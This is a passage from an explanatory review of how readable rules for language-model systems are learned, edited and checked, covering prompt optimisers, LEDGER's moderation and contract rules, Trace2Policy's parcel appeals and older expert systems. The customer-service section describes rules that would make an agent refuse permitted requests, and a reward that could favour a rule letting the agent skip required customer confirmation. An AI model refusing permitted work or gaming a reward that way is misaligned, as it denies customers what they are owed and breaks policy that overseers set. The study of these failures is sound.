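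The test results fit that interpretation. After the first round, the agent's success rate on the original 12 tasks had risen from 62.5% to 70.8%. On all 22 tasks it was 54.5%, slightly below the 56.8% of the agent before optimisation. With two attempts per task, that means the agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts on the 10 new tasks, down from 10 of 20 before. A difference of three attempts is weak evidence, and Wang and colleagues work for a company whose own optimiser won the comparison. Still, a reader can easily see the lessons in the prompt without having them written as rules.

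*TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of reading. Its system also optimises a whole prompt, but before each rewrite a model sorts the proposed feedback into general rules, patches for single cases, and comments on style. The system keeps only the general rules. An instruction to list every item before counting is a general rule, while an instruction to count tomatoes as vegetables is a patch. The model treats names, quantities and rare conditions taken from the current training examples as signs of a patch. It also consults a bank of previously accepted rules, because advice that recurs is more likely to be general.

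Fu and colleagues express the problem with a formula:

inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope).

The scope of an instruction is its average relevance to the inputs, from 0 to 1. A 300-token prompt with an average scope of 0.2 has an inefficiency of 240, while a 150-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 30. Inefficiency is a way of thinking about the problem, and the system never calculates it. A program can count tokens but can't measure scope directly, so a model judges whether each rewrite has made the instructions narrower.

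In one experiment, the optimisers trained on puzzles with three objects, and Fu and colleagues tested the resulting prompts on puzzles with seven. REVOLVE is another optimiser that works from written feedback.

| Prompt | Tokens | Seven-object puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 41 | 42.0% |
| After TextGrad | 351 | 39.8% |
| After REVOLVE | 131 | 43.9% |
| After TextReg | 160 | 47.0% |

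TextGrad's prompt became more than eight times as long and did slightly worse than the starting prompt on these puzzles. Length alone does not explain the results, because REVOLVE's prompt was shorter than TextReg's and solved fewer puzzles. When Fu and colleagues removed the sorting step, accuracy on harder puzzles fell for all four models they tested. However, sorting lowers accuracy on familiar cases. On new three-object puzzles, TextReg was about two points less accurate than TextGrad on average.

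A narrow rule, such as the returns desk's rule about recalled batteries, can also be necessary. TextReg's sorting step would penalise that rule for naming a product and for covering a rare case. A reader who knows about the recall would keep it, which is a reason to let people see what the sorting step discards.

### Checking rules against a policy

A reader can also check a rule against a standard that the score does not measure. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, built a customer-service agent on Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model. The agent serves simulated retail and airline customers and consults a written policy split into separate documents. After failed conversations, the same model acts as the optimiser model and appends rules to these documents. The finished rules alone raised the agent's success rate from 72.6% to 77.4%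 in retail and from 56.0% to 68.5% in airline.

A conversation earns a reward of 1 if the final database matches the correct one and the customer received the required information, and 0 otherwise. This reward can favour a rule that breaks the policy, which requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before it changes a record. Suppose a new rule told the agent to cancel a booking as soon as the customer asked. The database would end up the same as if the agent had waited for a "yes", so the reward would not fall. It might even rise, because a shorter conversation gives a small model fewer chances to make a mistake. An agent that picked a flight without asking would also earn the reward whenever it picked the one the customer wanted.

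Zhang and colleagues therefore have the model review each new or rewritten rule twice, each time looking for a conversation with a different customer in which following the rule would break the policy. If it finds one both times, the program blocks the rule. Over two rounds, this blocked 30 of 220 proposed edits. For 21 of the 30, at least one review found that the rule would make the agent refuse or obstruct something the policy allows. These were mostly rules that generalised too far from a few failures. For four, at least one review found that the agent would make a choice that belonged to the customer.

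No review that led to a block cited a missing confirmation, one of the dangers that motivated the check. The optimiser model may never have proposed a rule with this flaw, or the reviews may have missed it. The same 12-billion-parameter model wrote and reviewed the rules, so its reviews may repeat the errors it made in writing them. Zhang and colleagues did not test their safeguards one at a time, so the effect of the reviews on the final system is unknown.

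Readable rules can also reveal faults in the documents an agent uses. One of the first airline rules required the agent to open both the booking and modification documents when a customer wanted to change baggage. The rule was necessary because the baggage allowance appeared only in the booking document, which the agent often didn't open when changing a reservation. Someone who read the rule could trace the problem to how Zhang and colleagues had divided the policy, then correct the documents directly.

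### What readers miss

Five of the rules that passed review in Zhang and colleagues' study later proved harmful. The program found them by running the agent six times on each task in a set, with and without the latest edits, and looking for tasks that had become much harder. One rule extended a procedure for basic-economy tickets to other cabins. The agent has to upgrade a basic-economy ticket's cabin before changing the flight, but it must make both changes at once for other tickets, because two steps leave an extra payment in the database. The broader rule seems reasonable unless the reader remembers this detail. After the edit, the agent failed all six attempts at one task and cited the rule each time.

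Reading individual rules also gives little idea of how a system treats whole groups of people. Butler and colleagues give an example from credit-risk data, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled applicants "at risk" or "not at risk" directly, without rules. Half of the test applicants belonged to each class, and the model was right 50.7% of the time, which could have meant simply that the task was difficult. But counting its answers by class showed that it had labelled 81% of the applicants "at risk".

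This imbalance is not visible in the overall score. Out of 50 applicants who are at risk, such a model labels about 41 correctly, but out of 50 who are not, it labels only about 10 correctly. The total of 51 out of 100 is close to chance, yet a lender using the model would turn away most of its good customers. The evolved features were right 69.0% of the time, and their accuracy was much more even across the two classes.

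Anyone could find the bias by counting the direct model's answers, without reading any features, although Butler and colleagues say that their readable features expose it. Readable rules require the same count. One evolved feature is whether an applicant has fewer than 15 satisfactory credit accounts. A credit officer can judge from the wording whether that is a sensible warning sign, but not whether it applies to a tenth of applicants or to most of them.

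She also can't tell whether the answers fed into the formula are correct. A model checks each applicant for the ten features, and Butler and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic. They recommend measuring the accuracy of these answers separately from that of the final decisions.

### Small edits with large effects

Reviewers naturally give a short edit less attention than a long one. Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *ELMER*, tested how well the size of an edit predicts its effect, using programs that decide when to buy and sell financial contracts. They ran each program before and after an edit on the same historical prices and calculated

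change in behaviour = time steps with a different trading signal ÷ all time steps.

Changing one comparison, such as "greater than" to "less than", can alter nearly every decision, while a long rewrite can change none. Across edits made directly to the code, the rank correlation between edit size and change in behaviour was 0.44. A value of 1 would mean that larger edits always had larger effects, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

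In the main system, a model edits an English description of the trading policy, which is then translated into code. The correlation for these edits was 0.88, but Siper and colleagues measured the size of each edit in the resulting code, so the figure does not show that a reviewer could judge an edit by the number of English words it changes. They had also trained the model to make small, medium or large changes in behaviour on request, which may account for much of the difference. Even with this training, the relationship was noisy, and 9% of the English edits caused a severe loss of trading performance, compared with 14% of the code edits.

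The training was necessary because the words "low", "medium" and "high" had almost no effect by themselves. The correlation between the requested and actual change was 0.018 when a model received these labels without having learned what they meant for behaviour, and 0.824 after the full training. An instruction to make only a minor edit may therefore do little to limit what the edit changes. The experiments cover only trading programs, so the exact figures may not apply to other kinds of rules.

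The same problem could easily arise at the returns desk. Suppose that 40 of the 100 past returns were refunds for unopened items sent back within 30 days. If someone changed "at most 30 days old" to "more than 30 days old" in the refund rule, all 40 customers would lose their automatic refund. This two-word edit would change at least 40% of the desk's decisions. By contrast, someone could expand "arrived damaged" into a paragraph about cracks, chips, dents and tears without changing any outcome.

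### What a line-by-line comparison tells a reviewer

A line-by-line comparison of two rule sets shows which rule changed and how its stated condition changed. A reviewer can then judge whether the edit makes sense, whether it conflicts with a written policy, and whether it seems to fit only one past case. The comparison does not show how many cases the edit will affect, whether another rule will now apply to them, or how the executing model will interpret the new wording.

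The manager's exception for damaged final-sale items, for example, looked sensible but also changed the outcome for three scratched clearance items. She could have found these by running both versions on the 100 past returns and listing the returns whose outcomes differed.

She could make the same list for two versions of an optimised prompt and learn just as much about the outcomes. Separate rules would make the next step easier, because she could go from the list back to the exception she had just written and narrow it. If an optimiser had rewritten the whole prompt, she would first have to find out which of its changes had affected the outcomes for the scratched goods.

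## What happens to an edit when rules overlap?

Two rules overlap when some case fits both, and an edit to one can then change which cases the other is used for. When the returns desk manager exempted damaged items from the final-sale rule, three scratched clearance items came under the damage rule, which she had not changed, and the desk replaced them.

### How one rule depends on the others

A short formula gives the full condition of a rule in an ordered list. If P₁ to Pₖ are the written conditions of the first k rules, rule k decides a case only when

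Pₖ is true and P₁, P₂, …, Pₖ₋₁ are all false.

The returns desk checks its rules on final-sale and damaged items before its refund rule. The refund rule seems to cover everyone who sends back an unopened item within 30 days, but it applies only if the item was not on final sale and did not arrive damaged.

An earlier rule can also mask a later one by deciding cases meant for the later one. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle, and the manager adds "If the manufacturer has recalled the item, refund it" to the bottom of the list. The shop sold many of these kettles in a final sale. The desk reaches the final-sale rule first, so it refuses to refund those kettles despite the recall. If the shop had sold all the kettles that way, the recall rule would never apply, and nobody could tell this from its wording.

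Adding an exception to a rule, or deleting the rule, removes cases from it but doesn't decide their outcome. The cracked lamp led to a replacement only because the damage rule also covered it. Without that rule, the default would have passed the lamp to staff. If the shop changed the default from "pass to staff" to "refuse", the outcome would change for every return that no rule covers, even though the rules themselves stayed the same.

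Overlap also makes edits harder when the rules are unordered. In AutoSpec, narrowing one rule does not clear a false alarm if another rule flags the same run. Both rules need editing, and a search that makes one edit at a time can miss this repair because neither edit raises the score on its own.

The number of possible overlaps grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so three rules make three pairs, ten make 45 and 62 make 1,891. Most pairs will not overlap, but someone has to find the ones that do. Checking pairs is not always enough, because an outcome can depend on three rules at once, and 62 rules make 37,820 groups of three.

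### A new rule on 1,000 returns

Suppose the shop now has 1,000 past returns whose correct outcomes are known, and the desk decides 800 of them correctly. Customers often complain about items that do not work, so the optimiser model proposes a new rule for the top of the list: "If the customer says that the item does not work, replace it." The rule matches 120 of the 1,000 returns.

| Returns that the new rule matches | Number | Before | After | Right outcome | Effect |
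|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items that never worked | 46 | Pass to staff | Replace | Replace | Fix |
| Final-sale items that never worked | 4 | Refuse | Replace | Replace | Fix |
| Final-sale items that wore out in use | 35 | Refuse | Replace | Refuse | Regression |
| Sealed chargers that do not work with the customer's phone | 10 | Refund | Replace | Refund | Regression |
| Items that arrived broken | 20 | Replace | Replace | Replace | Stays right |
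| Ordinary items that wore out in use | 5 | Pass to staff | Replace | Refuse | Stays wrong |

The rule produces 50 fixes and 45 regressions, a net gain of five. Accuracy rises from 80.0% to 80.5%, so a loop that selects edits only by accuracy would keep this one. But the rule changed the correctness of 95 decisions, and 95 coin tosses could easily split 50 to 45. On the next 1,000 returns, the net effect could easily be a loss.

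Most of the regressions come from the overlap with the final-sale rule. If the optimiser model adds "do not apply to final-sale items", the final-sale rule covers the 35 worn-out items again and the desk refuses them. The change also undoes four fixes for final-sale items that never worked, like the radio that would not switch on. That leaves 46 fixes and 10 regressions.

| Version of the new rule | Fixes | Regressions | Net gain | Correct out of 1,000 |
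|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of the list | 50 | 45 | 5 | 805 |
| At the top, with an exclusion for final-sale items | 46 | 10 | 36 | 836 |
| At the bottom of the list, with no exclusion | 46 | 0 | 46 | 846 |

Moving the rule to the bottom works better still. The refund rule then decides the chargers, and the new rule receives only returns that the desk would otherwise have passed to staff. A rule there can fill gaps but can't correct an earlier rule. The desk would keep refusing the radio until someone put a rule or an exception where it could override the final-sale rule, and any such edit could override that rule in too many cases.

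### How LEDGER orders its rules

Badhe and Tiwari designed LEDGER, the system that wrote the moderation rules in earlier sections, around this problem, which they call the rule-overlap trap. When an optimiser model is shown only errors, it writes conditions that fit them but often also fit similar cases the system was already deciding correctly.

LEDGER leaves the official policy unchanged and compares the decisions made with and without the learned rules. Each case is then a fix, a regression, a preserved case (right both times) or a miss (wrong both times). Only fixes and regressions change the accuracy of the whole rule set. LEDGER also scores each rule by subtracting regressions from fixes among the cases where the executing model cited that rule. These scores add up to the total for the whole set only if the model cites exactly one rule per changed case, but it sometimes cites two or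 none.

The policy has sections, such as one for hate speech and one for offensive language. Within each section, LEDGER sorts its rules into exception rules and violation rules. The executing model checks the exception rules first, and goes on to the violation rules only if no exception applies. If no rule in any section applies, the model falls back on the official policy. Before writing the first draft, LEDGER checks whether the policy alone is too strict or too lenient on the training cases. It allots more exception rules if the policy is too strict, and more violation rules if it is too lenient.

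Each rule has a "do not apply when" limit, so the optimiser model can widen the rule's trigger to cover more errors and use the limit to protect decisions that are already right.

A rule set for consumer contracts shows how the tiers and exclusions work together. Many contracts have a clause that lets the company change the terms and treats continued use of the service as acceptance. Such a clause fits two categories in the official policy, one for unilateral changes and one for consent by mere use. The executing model often chose the wrong category when it had only the policy. LEDGER's exception rule assigns these clauses to consent by use. It excludes clauses that tell users to review the contract periodically, and those go on to a violation rule about unilateral changes. One extra sentence in a contract can therefore change the verdict, and a reader has to look at both rules to see why.

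### Lock, repair and prune

After each round, LEDGER decides what to do with every rule from its record on the training cases. For hate speech, it used HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. One rule treats swearing as normal when the writer uses it for emphasis and does not attack anyone. The executing model cited it for 47 of the 480 training posts, with 19 fixes, 23 preserved cases, 3 regressions and 2 misses. LEDGER calculates three figures:

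- accuracy when cited = (19 + 23) ÷ 47 = 89.4%
- fix precision = 19 ÷ (19 + 3) = 86.4%
- net gain = 19 − 3 = 16 posts

LEDGER locks a rule, so that later rounds cannot reword it, if the first two figures are at least 80% and the net gain is above zero. The rule also must not increase the number of harmless posts about protected groups that the system labels as hate speech. Only the swearing rule passed, out of ten.

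| Rule | Fixes | Preserved | Regressions | Misses | Accuracy when cited | Fix precision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing for emphasis is normal | 19 | 23 | 3 | 2 | 89.4% | 86.4% | Lock |
| Discussing crime or scandal is normal | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 83.3% | 66.7% | Repair |
| Malicious use of severe slurs is hate speech | 3 | 93 | 2 | 19 | 82.1% | 60.0% | Repair |
| Abrasive grievances about a group are offensive, not hateful | 16 | 14 | 8 | 25 | 47.6% | 66.7% | Repair |

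The slur rule shows why LEDGER uses fix precision. Its accuracy is good, at 82.1%, but the policy alone would also have got 93 of its 96 correct decisions right. The rule affected correctness in only five cases, fixing three decisions and breaking two. The grievance rule is wrong more often than it is right, but it is still useful because it raises the number of correct decisions on the same 63 posts from 22 with the policy alone to 30.

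LEDGER prunes an unlocked rule if the executing model never cites it, or if the rule lowers accuracy without reducing false accusations of hate speech. It keeps at least one rule for each verdict in each active section. It sends all other unlocked rules to the optimiser model for repair, along with each rule's fixes, regressions and misses. The optimiser tightens the rule's exclusion to avoid the regressions and adjusts its trigger to catch the misses.

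Locking a rule fixes its wording but not which cases reach it. In the contract rules, one exception treats a term as fair if it lets users close their own accounts, unless it also limits the company's liability or lets the company close accounts. A later rule, which LEDGER locked, treats a term as unfair if it lets the company change prices on its own. Read literally, a term that allows price rises at any time and lets users close their accounts fits the exception first and counts as fair. A lawyer who noticed this could add price changes to those exclusions. Such terms would then reach the locked rule and count as unfair, although the rule's record included none of them when LEDGER locked it.

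For this reason, Badhe and Tiwari's LEDGER rescores the complete rule set before it accepts an update. The new score would reflect a change like the lawyer's only if the labelled data included terms of this kind.

### How well LEDGER works

Badhe and Tiwari compared LEDGER with two simpler methods on 500 new HateXplain posts. In one, the optimiser model received only errors and wrote a flat list of rules, with no tiers or exclusions. In the other, the model rewrote the whole rule set in each of three rounds, and the program kept the best version. The last column gives the share of non-hateful posts mentioning a protected group that the system labelled as hate speech.

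| Method | Fixes | Regressions | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Subgroup false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | – | – | 60.2% | 58.88 | 40.88% |
| Flat rules | 89 | 96 | 58.8% | 59.11 | 7.30% |
| Whole-playbook rewriting | 68 | 27 | 68.4% | 67.10 | 27.74% |
| LEDGER | 79 | 37 | 68.6% | 68.35 | 16.79% |

The flat rules fixed more errors than LEDGER did, but they also broke almost a third of the 301 decisions that the policy alone had got right. Their low false-positive rate is misleading, because they also missed much of the real hate speech. The F1 score for hate speech fell from 72.04 to 57.74.

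LEDGER's advantage over rewriting the whole rule set is much less certain. The gap in accuracy is one post out of 500. The gap in macro-F1 is 1.25 points, and the rewritten rules' score falls well inside the 95% confidence interval for LEDGER's score (64.06 to 72.22). Rewriting also caused fewer regressions. But LEDGER wrongly accused fewer people, with 23 false positives among 137 posts against 38 for rewriting. Its scores also varied less across six pairings of optimiser and executing models, ranging from 64.05 to 68.35, compared with 62.16 to 67.10 for rewriting.

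The comparison also doesn't show which part of LEDGER prevents regressions, because the flat rules lacked the tiers, the exclusions and any check against decisions that were already right. The optimiser model that rewrote whole rule sets was given examples of correct decisions, and its results were close to LEDGER's. Showing the optimiser which decisions to preserve may therefore matter as much as the order of the rules.

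Locking and repairing rules contributed nothing to the main HateXplain score, because LEDGER used the first draft, which did best in validation and still included the nine rules marked for repair. With half as much training data, repairs raised macro-F1 on the same test posts from 60.48 to 65.36 and cut regressions from 50 to 34. On consumer contracts, they raised macro-F1 from 83.80 to 86.01, with nine more fixes and one more regression.

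The contract results are the strongest. Macro-F1 rose from 74.89 to 86.01, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. LEDGER had 46 fixes and nine regressions on 350 contract terms, or about five fixes per regression, compared with about two on HateXplain. The legal categories may simply be easier to separate than insults, jokes and hatred.

### More false accusations on a second dataset

On Social Bias Frames (SBIC), a set of posts labelled for implied prejudice, LEDGER raised accuracy from 73.14% to 80.00%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 7.41% to 18.52% on non-hateful posts that mentioned one of the groups Badhe and Tiwari tracked. The test set had only 27 such posts, so false positives rose from two to five, which is weak evidence of harm. However, all six learned rule sets they tested on this dataset mislabelled more of the 27 posts than the policy alone did, with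 between four and twelve errors each.

The likely cause is the kind of error the rules had to correct. With the policy alone, missed cases of implied prejudice on SBIC outnumbered errors of the opposite kind by nine to one. LEDGER therefore wrote more violation rules, and some of their triggers also matched harmless posts about the same groups.

LEDGER's scoring formula allows this. It subtracts nothing from a rule set's score until subgroup false positives have risen by ten percentage points, and then only the equivalent of a quarter of a point of macro-F1 for each further point. A rise like the one on the SBIC test posts would subtract about 0.3 points, while the gain in macro-F1 was 4.16. When Badhe and Tiwari removed the ten-point allowance, the false positives fell to four posts, but macro-F1 dropped to 68.96, slightly below the 69.49 achieved with the policy alone.

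### The same rules with other models

Badhe and Tiwari also had two optimiser models write rules for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then gave those rules unchanged to two other executing models. The table shows macro-F1 on the HateXplain test posts, with fixes and regressions in brackets.

| Executing model | Policy alone | Rules by Gemini 4 Argon | Rules by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.88 | 68.35 (79, 37) | 66.49 (73, 39) |
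| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 58.34 | 64.97 (62, 31) | 64.05 (68, 44) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.89 | 67.85 (95, 30) | 64.85 (83, 28) |

The rules helped every model, and GLM-5.2 gained more than the model they were written for. This is good evidence that a rule set as a whole can still help after a change of model, but weaker evidence about single rules. Each model's fixes and regressions are measured against its own earlier decisions, so a rule that corrects one model's mistakes may overlap with what another model already does well.

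Rule sets with similar scores can also differ in how often they mislabel posts about the same group. The test data included 23 non-hateful posts that mentioned African people, and Flash-Lite labelled 14 of them as hate speech when given only the policy. Argon's rules reduced that number to 8, while Opus's rules left it at 14.

### Older experience with large rule bases

Engineers met the same difficulties decades ago in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure computer systems. Soloway (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. On average, about 60 rules changed each week, in a set with more than 19 million pairs of rules. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change,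 so the company developed a new rule language, RIME, for its replacement.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, trace much of the difficulty in expert systems to rules whose purpose nobody had stated clearly. They also criticise hidden methods of choosing between rules that fit the same case, because these make a rule's effect hard to predict. Their own system lets the person writing the rules state the method. By default, it follows any preference that person has declared, then favours the more specific rule, and finally picks the newest.

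Specificity can't settle every conflict at the returns desk. A rule about damaged final-sale items is more specific than one about final-sale items, because every case that fits the first also fits the second. But a rule about final-sale items and a rule about items that arrived damaged only partly overlap, so neither is more specific. If the manager had declared no preference between them, the outcome for the cracked lamp would depend on which rule she had written last.

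Firewalls, which decide what traffic may enter or leave a computer network, are a useful comparison because their rules leave little to interpretation. The rules refer to things like network addresses, and a program typically applies the first one that matches. Even so, Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues describe managing the rules as complex and error-prone in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (2005), and conclude that adding or changing one requires a thorough analysis of where it should go. Liu names rule changes as a major cause of errors in *Firewall policy change-impact analysis*.

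In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) examined corporate firewalls from two manufacturers and found that more complex rule sets also tended to have more errors. Newer versions of the software did not appear to help. The link between complexity and errors does not prove that overlap caused them, since administrators of a complex network have more chances to make mistakes of any kind. In an earlier survey, Wool warned that his rule sets came from organisations that had paid for an outside audit, so badly configured firewalls may have been over-represented.

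Outside events can force edits even when a rule set works well. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that legislators amend and repeal laws at irregular intervals, and that the difficulty of keeping legal expert systems up to date had limited their practical use. Moderation policies and shop rules change too, so even a rule set that has been carefully checked for overlaps will need checking again.

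### Letting a model remove contradictions

A language model can look for conflicts itself. *MoRE-LLM* (Koebler, Thon and Buettner, 2025) combines a small classifier with rules that approximate it, and uses GPT-4 to correct the rules and delete bad ones. In income data, GPT-4 found one rule that predicted an income above $50,000 for husbands aged 30 to 40 and another that predicted the opposite for the same group. It deleted the second rule on the grounds that age and marital status are not enough to determine income. That argument applies equally to the rule it kept, so it doesn't justify the choice.

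With a neural network as the classifier, GPT-4's edits cut the rules for each of three datasets from 21 to between 10 and 15. Accuracy stayed at 76% for diabetes but fell from 85% to 84% for income and from 74% to 69% for credit. GPT-4 also reworded or deleted rules for other reasons, so these results don't measure the effect of removing contradictions alone.

Contradictions like the one about husbands are the easiest to find because the two rules have the same condition. Rules that overlap only in part are harder to judge, and in this system their text does not show which one will apply. Koebler and colleagues store the training example that led to each rule, and when several rules fit a case, the program uses the one whose example is most similar to the case. A separate component then selects either that rule or the classifier. In the version with a neural network, rules determined the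 output in only 12% to 14% of test cases, although they fitted 49% to 66%. Someone could therefore edit a rule that has no influence on the cases she cares about.

### How far order and exceptions contain the problem

Badhe and Tiwari cite decision lists and ripple-down rules as evidence that order and exceptions stop new rules from corrupting old ones. This is right when a program enforces the structure, because an edit can then affect only the cases that reach it. The effect on those cases can still be bad, as the three scratched items at the returns desk show.

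LEDGER has a similar structure, but only as instructions in a prompt. The measured protection is substantial but incomplete:

| Test | Correct decisions with the policy alone | Decisions lost with LEDGER | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 301 | 37 | 12.3% |
| SBIC | 256 | 25 | 9.8% |
| Consumer contracts | 263 | 9 | 3.4% |

Overlap probably didn't cause all of these losses, because the model can misjudge a post even when only one rule fits it. The totals don't separate losses caused by overlap from those caused by misjudgment.

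Order and exclusions also make each rule harder to understand on its own. Each exclusion repeats part of another rule's subject, so a change to one rule can leave an outdated exclusion in another. The largest set that LEDGER produced in these experiments has 11 rules, which make 55 pairs, few enough for a patient reviewer to check by hand. No experiment has tested LEDGER on a set of 62 rules, and the history of XCON suggests that a system can keep performing well long after its rules become hard to change.

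## Does it matter whether code or a language model carries out the rules?

Code, question trees and prompts require judgement at different points, so they differ in what can change when a new model carries out the rules. Even code depends on someone's choice of predicates, the yes-or-no tests that make up the rules. The table compares the three forms, using the example of the undamaged jacket in a torn box.

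| Form | Judged in advance | What happens to the jacket | What a new executing model can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Which facts the shop records and tests | Staff fill in the damage field, and the program does the rest | Nothing |
| Tree of questions | Which questions to ask and where each answer leads | A model answers the damage question, and the program does the rest | The answers, and therefore the path through the tree |
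| Prompt | The wording and order of the rules | A model reads everything and gives an outcome | Any part of the decision |

Most experiments that compare these forms measure accuracy instead of the effect of editing the rules. They are therefore indirect evidence about control, but they show how much the results depend on the model that carries out the rules.

### How Trace2Policy learned its rules

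*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a major Chinese logistics company uses when someone disputes who is liable for a damaged parcel. The system reads the parcel's records and recommends that an auditor approve or reject the appeal. To build it, the company recorded two expert auditors working on 555 cases, and a language model drafted 62 rules from the usable records of their work.

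The team then corrected the rules over eight rounds. In each round it ran them on 10 to 20 new cases and looked for errors, which occurred when no rule covered the case, a rule gave the wrong action, or two rules contradicted each other. The team grouped errors with the same cause before editing, so that one edit could correct several. The eight rounds took about 70 hours of expert time. An automated version, in which models diagnosed the errors and wrote the edits, reached similar accuracy for $5 to $10.

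In the fifth round, accuracy fell from 90% to 70% because a rule from the third round rejected an appeal if the record showed a code for shared liability. The auditing software displays only the current code, which a reviewer may have just changed while handling the appeal. The team rewrote the rule to rely on the reviewer's description of the action taken, and accuracy returned to 90%.

The faulty rule was readable, but it was based on a mistaken assumption about what the field recorded, which nobody could see from the wording. Code would have repeated the mistake on every case, because a program applies a predicate exactly, even when the predicate tests the wrong thing.

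### A program against a prompt

A curator at the company also wrote the rules as a Python program and extended it over 22 days of use. The program checks its rules in a fixed order, stops at the first one that gives a decision, and never calls a model. Zha and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, which received the refined rules in its prompt. About a quarter of the 993 test appeals should have been rejected.

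| System | Accuracy | Share of the correct rejections it found | Share of its own rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every appeal | 74.6% | 0% | – |
| Opus without rules | 43.8% | 52% | 23% |
| Opus with the refined rules | 69.8% | 12% | 29% |
| Python program | 79.6% | 39% | 69% |

The program beat the prompt by 9.8 percentage points, but the two also differ in their rules. The program is a separate implementation with 22 days of additional rules, and it lacks at least one rule that the prompt contains. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that the gap reflects both the use of code and differences in engineering. Separating these effects would require a program and a prompt with the same rules, which they leave to future work.

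How a case is presented may matter as much as the form of the rules. In a separate test on 111 cases, Opus had the refined rules in its prompt and received each case either as raw web page text or as a compact summary. Accuracy was 65.7% with the raw text and 79.6% with the summary, a larger difference than the one between the program and the prompt.

The program's advantage over approving everything is also smaller on appeals outside the 993 that the team used to develop the rules. On 1,462 appeals from just before the 22 days, the program scored 77.3% and approving everything would have scored 76.6%, a difference of about ten cases. The program is still more useful than its accuracy suggests, because it found 29% of the appeals that should have been rejected, while approving everything would find none.

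All these figures depend on labels that may favour the system. Auditors saw its recommendation before deciding, and their decisions were used as the correct answers. People often defer to a computer's suggestion, so the program's scores may be too high by an unknown amount. Zha and colleagues call this their most important caveat for anyone who evaluates a system on such labels, and propose a study in which auditors decide without seeing the recommendation.

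### Replacing a default with a model

When the program finds no decisive evidence, it approves the appeal. Many designers would send such cases to a language model instead, reasoning that rules can handle the routine cases and a model the rest. Zha and colleagues tested this by removing the default approval and sending undecided cases to Opus.

| Appeals | Share sent to Opus | Accuracy with the default | Accuracy with Opus |
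|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used in development | 13.3% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| 1,462 from before the 22 days | 15.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| 894 from a recent week | 19.7% | 76.8% | 72.5% |

Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.3 points. Zha and colleagues attribute the loss entirely to false rejections, because Opus tended to reject appeals although auditors approve about three-quarters of them. That explanation fits the 1,462 earlier appeals, where false rejections rose from 59 to 140, but not the recent week, where they rose by only ten while total errors rose by about 38.

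On the 1,462 appeals, Opus made 81 more false rejections than the default but only about 42 more errors in total, so it must have made about 39 fewer false approvals. In a comment on one edit to the program, the curator preferred too many rejections to too few, because people can reconsider a rejection but can't reverse an approval. By that standard, Opus might be the better choice even though it makes more mistakes.

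The company should decide what happens to cases the rules leave undecided. Code makes that decision easy to carry out, because the default is a few lines that anyone can find and change. If a language model handles those cases, no particular line sets its tendency to reject, so someone has to measure that tendency before trying to correct it.

### When rules make a strong model worse

Zha and colleagues also tested the systems on 139 appeals that had not been used to refine the rules by hand, and the ranking changed completely.

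| System | Accuracy | Share of the correct rejections it found |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every appeal | 77.0% | 0% |
| Python program | 74.1% | 28% |
| Opus with the original rules | 74.1% | 63% |
| Opus with the refined rules | 77.2% | 90% |
| Opus without rules | 82.7% | 56% |

Opus was most accurate with no rules. With the refined rules, it found far more of the appeals that deserved rejection, but it also rejected many that deserved approval. The rules also helped with a finer task, raising the share of appeals that Opus put in the right category from 36.7% to 48.0%. Whether the rules improved the system therefore depends on what the company most wants from it.

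The original, unrefined rules lowered Opus's accuracy by 8.6 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 7.2, but raised that of Kimi K2.5, a much weaker model on this task, by 22.8. Zha and colleagues call the harm "authority displacement", in which a capable model follows an explicit rule in cases where it would have been right without it. GLM-5 is an exception, because it was almost as accurate as Opus without rules but gained 3.8 points from them. Kimi's accuracy without rules was only 50.4%, far below the 77.0% for approving everything, so even crude guidance about the usual outcome could have produced much of its gain.

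A loss of accuracy is bad for the company, but it shows that the rules influenced the strong models. Someone who edits a rule needs that influence, but a bad rule influences the models just as much as a good one.

Better rules may help strong models too. On 64 questions about whether evidence counts as hearsay, legal rules refined over two rounds raised Opus's accuracy from 82.8% without rules to 92.2%. However, the team had used Opus's errors on those same questions to guide the first round of edits, so this was not a test on new cases. That round also made the rules stricter about statements that reveal someone's state of mind, and this cut Opus's score on statements offered for some purpose other than proving their truth from 13 out of 14 to 7. After the second round, Opus got all 14 right.

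### A tree fitted to one model's answers

A tree of questions takes the final decision away from the model. Gao and colleagues found that the resulting loss of accuracy can be very small. They tested SemTree on 8,276 cases in which a person asks whether a written rule applies to them. The possible decisions are "yes", "no", "irrelevant" and "more information needed". Under one rule, people who are new to tax credits must order a claim form. A user asks whether they need the form but mentions only where they live. The model answers "unknown" when asked whether the user meets a condition of the rule, "yes" when asked whether the user's question is on the rule's topic, and "unknown" when asked whether the user fails a condition. The tree then returns "more information needed".

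SemTree builds its tree from the answers that one particular model gives to a pool of questions. At each point it picks the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(all cases) − Σ (share of cases with answer a) × H(cases with answer a).

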